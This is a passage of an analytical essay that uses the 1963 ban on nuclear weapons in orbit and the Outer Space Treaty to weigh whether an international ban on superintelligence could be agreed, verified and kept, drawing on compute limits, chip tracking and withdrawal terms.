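The lower left entry is the expected value of a gain of 5 with probability 1 − *p* and a loss of 10 with probability *p*. Building alone beats mutual restraint only if 5 − 15*p* is greater than 3, which means *p* is below about 13%. Below that level, each side does better by building no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. A promise is then not enough, and a ban would need penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Critics who say that AI is too valuable to ban have this situation in mind.

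When *p* is above 13%, each side prefers to hold back if the other does. But if the other side is going to build anyway, the danger exists either way, and building too is slightly better than holding back for any *p* below 100%. So each side holds back only if it expects the other to, which is an assurance problem. The higher *p* is, the less confident a government needs to be that its rival will hold back. At a *p* of 15%, it would have to think this at least 77% likely, but at 30%, only about 22%.

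Orbital bombs have the same structure if the payoff for building alone is 2 instead of 5 and there is no catastrophe. Neither side wants to build first, but neither wants to be the only one without the weapon. Gilpatric described a similar position when he warned that the United States would follow if the Soviet Union armed its satellites. Kennedy's remark of October 1963 implies an even easier case, because a country that would hold back whatever its rival did needs no assurance. But the planning committee recommended restraint only as long as the Soviet Union also refrained.

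The 13% threshold depends on the numbers chosen for the example. If a catastrophe counts as −100, which is not excessive for the end of humanity, the threshold falls below 2%. The example also assumes that both governments believe in the same *p*, which may be its least realistic assumption. Suppose that, with the original numbers, one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 30%. The first will build, and the second, seeing this, will build too, even though it thinks the danger is severe.

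The superpowers had no such disagreement in 1963, since American experts saw little value in orbital bombs and Soviet leaders evidently did not value them enough to demand concessions for giving them up. The dispute over whether a ban on superintelligence would require governments to give up something they want depends largely on what they believe about *p*, and one confident government could be enough to prevent a ban.

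## Could compliance be checked, and has the ban held?

In 1963 the United States could count Soviet satellites but had no way to tell whether any of them carried a bomb. American officials accepted the ban anyway because they expected to notice any violation large enough to matter.

### How the superpowers expected to catch a cheat

American governments usually insisted on inspections in arms agreements. In 1960, when President Eisenhower proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of space, he asked for "appropriate verification" (Porteous, 2025, *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*). By 1962, Kennedy's advisers opposed a ban without inspections, but they also did not want foreign inspectors near American spy satellites. Those satellites were so secret that the government did not acknowledge the agency running them until 1992. Some inspection before launch might have been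 feasible, but the United States could not detect a warhead once it was in orbit.

The Soviet government had also been very wary of inspections, as its diplomat Igor Usachev told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department in September 1963. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on them, and Gromyko soon publicly offered the ban.

The senior officials who met on 8 October 1963 therefore discussed an arrangement with no inspections. The Joint Chiefs had earlier objected to a ban without inspections, but according to the US State Department's minutes, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, said that they opposed accepting inspection in this case. Foster still wanted to keep the right to ask for inspections later.

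Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, explained that the number of objects in orbit would serve as a check on compliance. That number would be fairly small, so the United States would have reason to worry if 100 to 500 appeared. Wiesner was arguing against an exception for nuclear-armed missile defences. Allowing large numbers of those, he said, would remove "the one check on the arrangement".

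Wiesner's reasoning implies that the United States could tolerate a few hidden bombs. The intelligence estimate of that July supports this, since by its figures even a small prompt strike needed at least 80 armed satellites. Poor checks can be enough when a cheat needs many bombs, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If American intelligence has only a 5% chance of exposing any one disguised bomb, a single bomb will stay hidden 95% of the time. But if the cheat needs 100 bombs and each runs the same independent risk, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%.

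The Pentagon planned a better way to check. Its Program 922 would have sent interceptors close to suspicious satellites, possibly with detectors for nuclear material, but it lost its funding during the Vietnam War and never flew a test. When the treaty came into force, each side relied on its own satellites, radars and intelligence to verify compliance. Article XII lets states visit one another's bases on the Moon, but it does not apply to satellites in Earth orbit.

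Wiesner's check no longer works, because a few hundred more satellites would not stand out among those already in orbit. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (Cotterell, 2026) gives an estimate of about 15,800 working satellites. Russia has also stopped telling the United Nations about its military satellites, starting with one launched in February 2026. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, who tracks spacecraft, thinks this violates a separate convention on registering space objects, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Ends 60-Year Practice of Reporting Military Satellites to UN* (2026). Other countries can still follow the satellites by radar, but they no longer get an official statement of what each one is for.

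### Finding a hidden AI project

A ban on superintelligence could tolerate much less cheating than the Outer Space Treaty. One hidden bomb in orbit would have added little to arsenals that already held thousands of warheads, but a single secretly built superintelligence could be decisive, because its makers might gain an overwhelming advantage or lose control of it.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore depends on finding the chips. Intelligence agencies and police in the member states would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would track new chips from the factory to prevent smuggling. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the declared data centres. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether they were running an existing model or training a new one. To detect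 banned research, the draft relies on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. This is probably its weakest part, since a few people can work on a better training method without leaving much for an inspector to find.

Inspectors would have to catch small violations, judging by the draft's own figures. If 16 H100 processors need two years to reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 1,600 need about a week. In two years, 1,600 could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the limit. They would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, which any large government could afford.

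The low limit partly solves this problem. Dozens of models have passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without becoming superintelligent, so a developer who slightly exceeds the limit probably gains little. As with Wiesner's satellites, a violation would have to grow before it became dangerous, and a larger one would be easier to find. But the chips could all be in one well-disguised building, whereas every satellite has to fly overhead. Also, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, while American officials had a fairly good idea of how many orbital bombs would matter.

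Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international security at Deakin University, doubts that governments could enforce a halt. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Amir accepts nuclear arms control as a model for the form of an AI agreement, with red lines, declared thresholds and channels for talking in a crisis. But a warhead programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas AI needs data, algorithms, computing power and talent, which are spread across the world economy. Amir points out that American export controls did not stop China from advancing. Within a year, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were supposed to prevent.

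Computing power is less widely spread than the other items on Amir's list. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, developers need thousands of them for the most advanced models, and few companies can make them. Inspectors who could account for the chips would not have to follow every researcher. The SMIC case suggests that the United States could not police a ban from outside China, though it is an imperfect test because China had never agreed to the American controls and had good reason to get round them. The United States would need inspectors in Chinese chip factories and data centres, and China would want the same access in return. The superpowers did not have to accept such inspections in 1963.

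Amir asks whether the United States would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that China was honouring it. In 1963 the United States came close to accepting such an arrangement with the Soviet Union, but it had little to lose if the Soviets cheated. The ban on orbital bombs resembles the measures that Amir does recommend for AI, such as requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force. A country benefits from such measures whatever its rivals do, so it has less need to check whether its rivals comply.

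### Leaving the agreement

The officials at the October 1963 meeting also wanted the option to withdraw. Rusk suggested language based on the test ban treaty, which lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. He disliked a draft that mentioned "technological advance" because it seemed to imply that the United States would put a weapon in orbit as soon as it had developed one. According to the US State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*, the officials concluded that the American statement on the resolution should leave room to reopen the question of verification and, if necessary, to withdraw.

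A state can leave the 1967 treaty with a year's notice and needs no reason. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July, recommends that a limit on training computation last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A state could leave early only because of extraordinary events and with four months' notice.

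Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead. But the notice period gives members little protection from a member that leaves, because a state that already had enough chips could start a prohibited training run on the day its notice expired. A year's notice gave more protection in 1967, when a rival would have needed years to build a useful force of armed satellites. The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to prevent such a run by making a departing state give up its large chip clusters first, but a government that thought its survival was at stake might refuse.

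### The Russian satellite

As far as is publicly known, no country has placed a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Soviet Union deployed FOBS but kept the armed missiles on the ground.

In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use in orbit against other satellites. President Putin denied it. That April, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that the United States and Japan had proposed to reaffirm Article IV. The US Defense Intelligence Agency repeated the accusation in a November 2026 report, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026).

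Three days after David's article, German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch such a satellite, called Sputnik-S, by the end of the year. According to the reports, it is fully built, has been in storage near Moscow for several years and could be launched within 60 days. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) says Sputnik-S is believed to be an operational version of Kosmos-2553, an earlier satellite intended to test the effects of radiation.

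The evidence that a launch is near is thin. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, points out that the German stories variously say that Russia "could" launch the satellite or "apparently plans" to. The stories do not give the probability that intelligence analysts assigned to a launch. German officials would neither confirm nor deny the reports, and Russia's embassy in Berlin called them propaganda and said that Russia strictly observes the Outer Space Treaty. Cole (2026), in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, reports that Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, said he did not think there was evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit.

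Even if the reports are right, Russia has not yet broken Article IV, because a satellite in storage is not in orbit. Russia would break it by launching the weapon into orbit, even if the weapon never exploded.

Such a weapon would do its damage in space, so one might be enough. Porteous cites a US government study that found a single small nuclear explosion at high altitude could disable every unprotected satellite in low orbit within weeks to months. Wiesner's reasoning fails here even if somebody counts every satellite correctly. One hidden violation of the space ban could now be disastrous, as it could be under a ban on superintelligence.

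Experts who met in Geneva in May 2026 looked for ways to detect a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) recommends combining several methods, because no single one is likely to be enough. These include inspecting launch sites and flying a satellite close to a suspect satellite to measure its radiation. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so the inspecting satellite would have to get very near, and the suspect satellite might move away.

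Detecting a violation would not settle how to respond to it. Russia can veto any UN Security Council resolution against itself, as it did in 2024. The United States and China also have vetoes, and they would be the first members of a council that would run the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues. If either country broke that agreement, the other would have to rely mainly on its own threats and those of its allies.

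### American weapons in orbit

In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, revealed that the United States had deployed weapons in orbit, which the government had never confirmed before (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*). Meink would not say whether the weapons physically damage their targets or interfere with them electronically. The Space Force said the weapons were for deterrence (Dinner, 2026, *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*).

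Nothing in the announcement suggests a breach of the treaty, since Article IV allows conventional weapons in orbit. These weapons were not the first there either. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) notes that the Soviet space station Salyut-3 test-fired an aircraft cannon in the 1970s.

States have thus armed space while keeping to the one prohibition they agreed on for orbit. A similarly narrow ban on superintelligence would let armies build very powerful AI that fell just short of the definition. The MIRI draft's limits on computation would make that harder, because they apply to military as well as commercial training runs. Armed forces would also have to give up much more than they did under Article IV.

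### Did the treaty make a difference?

A state that would never have done what a ban forbids can comply without being affected by it. For most of the treaty's history, states would probably have kept bombs out of orbit even without the treaty, because orbital bombs had little value.

The Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification* judges that the treaty did little to stop space from becoming crowded and contested, partly because the major powers preferred freedom of action to enforcing limits. It credits the 1963 test ban with reducing the threat of a nuclear arms race in orbit. It gives still more credit to the rules in American–Russian nuclear agreements against interfering with satellites.

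Some signs suggest that Article IV has had an effect. One is the State Department's 1967 opinion against a nuclear-armed missile defence in orbit, although the United States might not have built one anyway. Sputnik-S would be a better test, if it exists. According to the German reports, Russia has had the satellite ready for years and has not launched it. The treaty may be one reason, since Russian officials still say that they obey it. But Russia would also endanger its own satellites by using the weapon, and may prefer to keep it in reserve for a crisis.

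The temptation to break the ban has probably grown since 1967. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) explains that Russia regards destroying American satellites as part of its plans for nuclear war. The Geneva experts add that a state might want a nuclear weapon in orbit to counter very large groups of satellites, which did not exist when the superpowers signed the treaty. States can come to want weapons that they earlier agreed to restrict. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Finke includes in a survey of earlier agreements, limited defences against nuclear missiles for 30 years. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted to build such defences.

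The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan call the Outer Space Treaty "ultimately a weak legal instrument" because it has no real means of enforcement and no way to settle disputes for good, though they consider it the best option so far. Their criticism about enforcement is fair, as the Russian veto showed. They also speculate, as they acknowledge, that major powers may already have nuclear weapons in space. Their historical example, Starfish Prime, does not support this, because it was a test explosion five years before the treaty and the bomb was never stationed in orbit.

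The treaty also came up in an online discussion of *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a 2020 post by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. Aguirre called the space treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention "almost unreservedly good" agreements that had prevented arms races and left industry healthy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed, remembering the space treaty as a major obstacle to industry in space because it makes private ownership of asteroids or land on the Moon nearly impossible. Legal scholars Habryka had consulted a few years earlier found it so ambiguous that none expected it to last. Habryka thought the treaty had probably helped to demilitarise space, but was not sure that this had made nuclear war less likely.

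Another commenter defended the treaty as remarkably farsighted and blamed its later problems on governments that had failed to update it. The commenter also asked how the outcome could have been better if the 1967 talks had broken down. Habryka answered that laws are predictably hard to repeal, so the people who pass them are responsible for what happens when they go out of date.

Habryka's complaint about property does not count against the ban on orbital bombs, which is in a different article. The point about outdated laws is more serious for AI. Article IV has not needed much updating because a nuclear weapon is still easy to define, whereas a fixed limit on computation would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the limit, and Finke would make them review it after five years. Each revision would also give a reluctant government a chance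 to weaken the limit.
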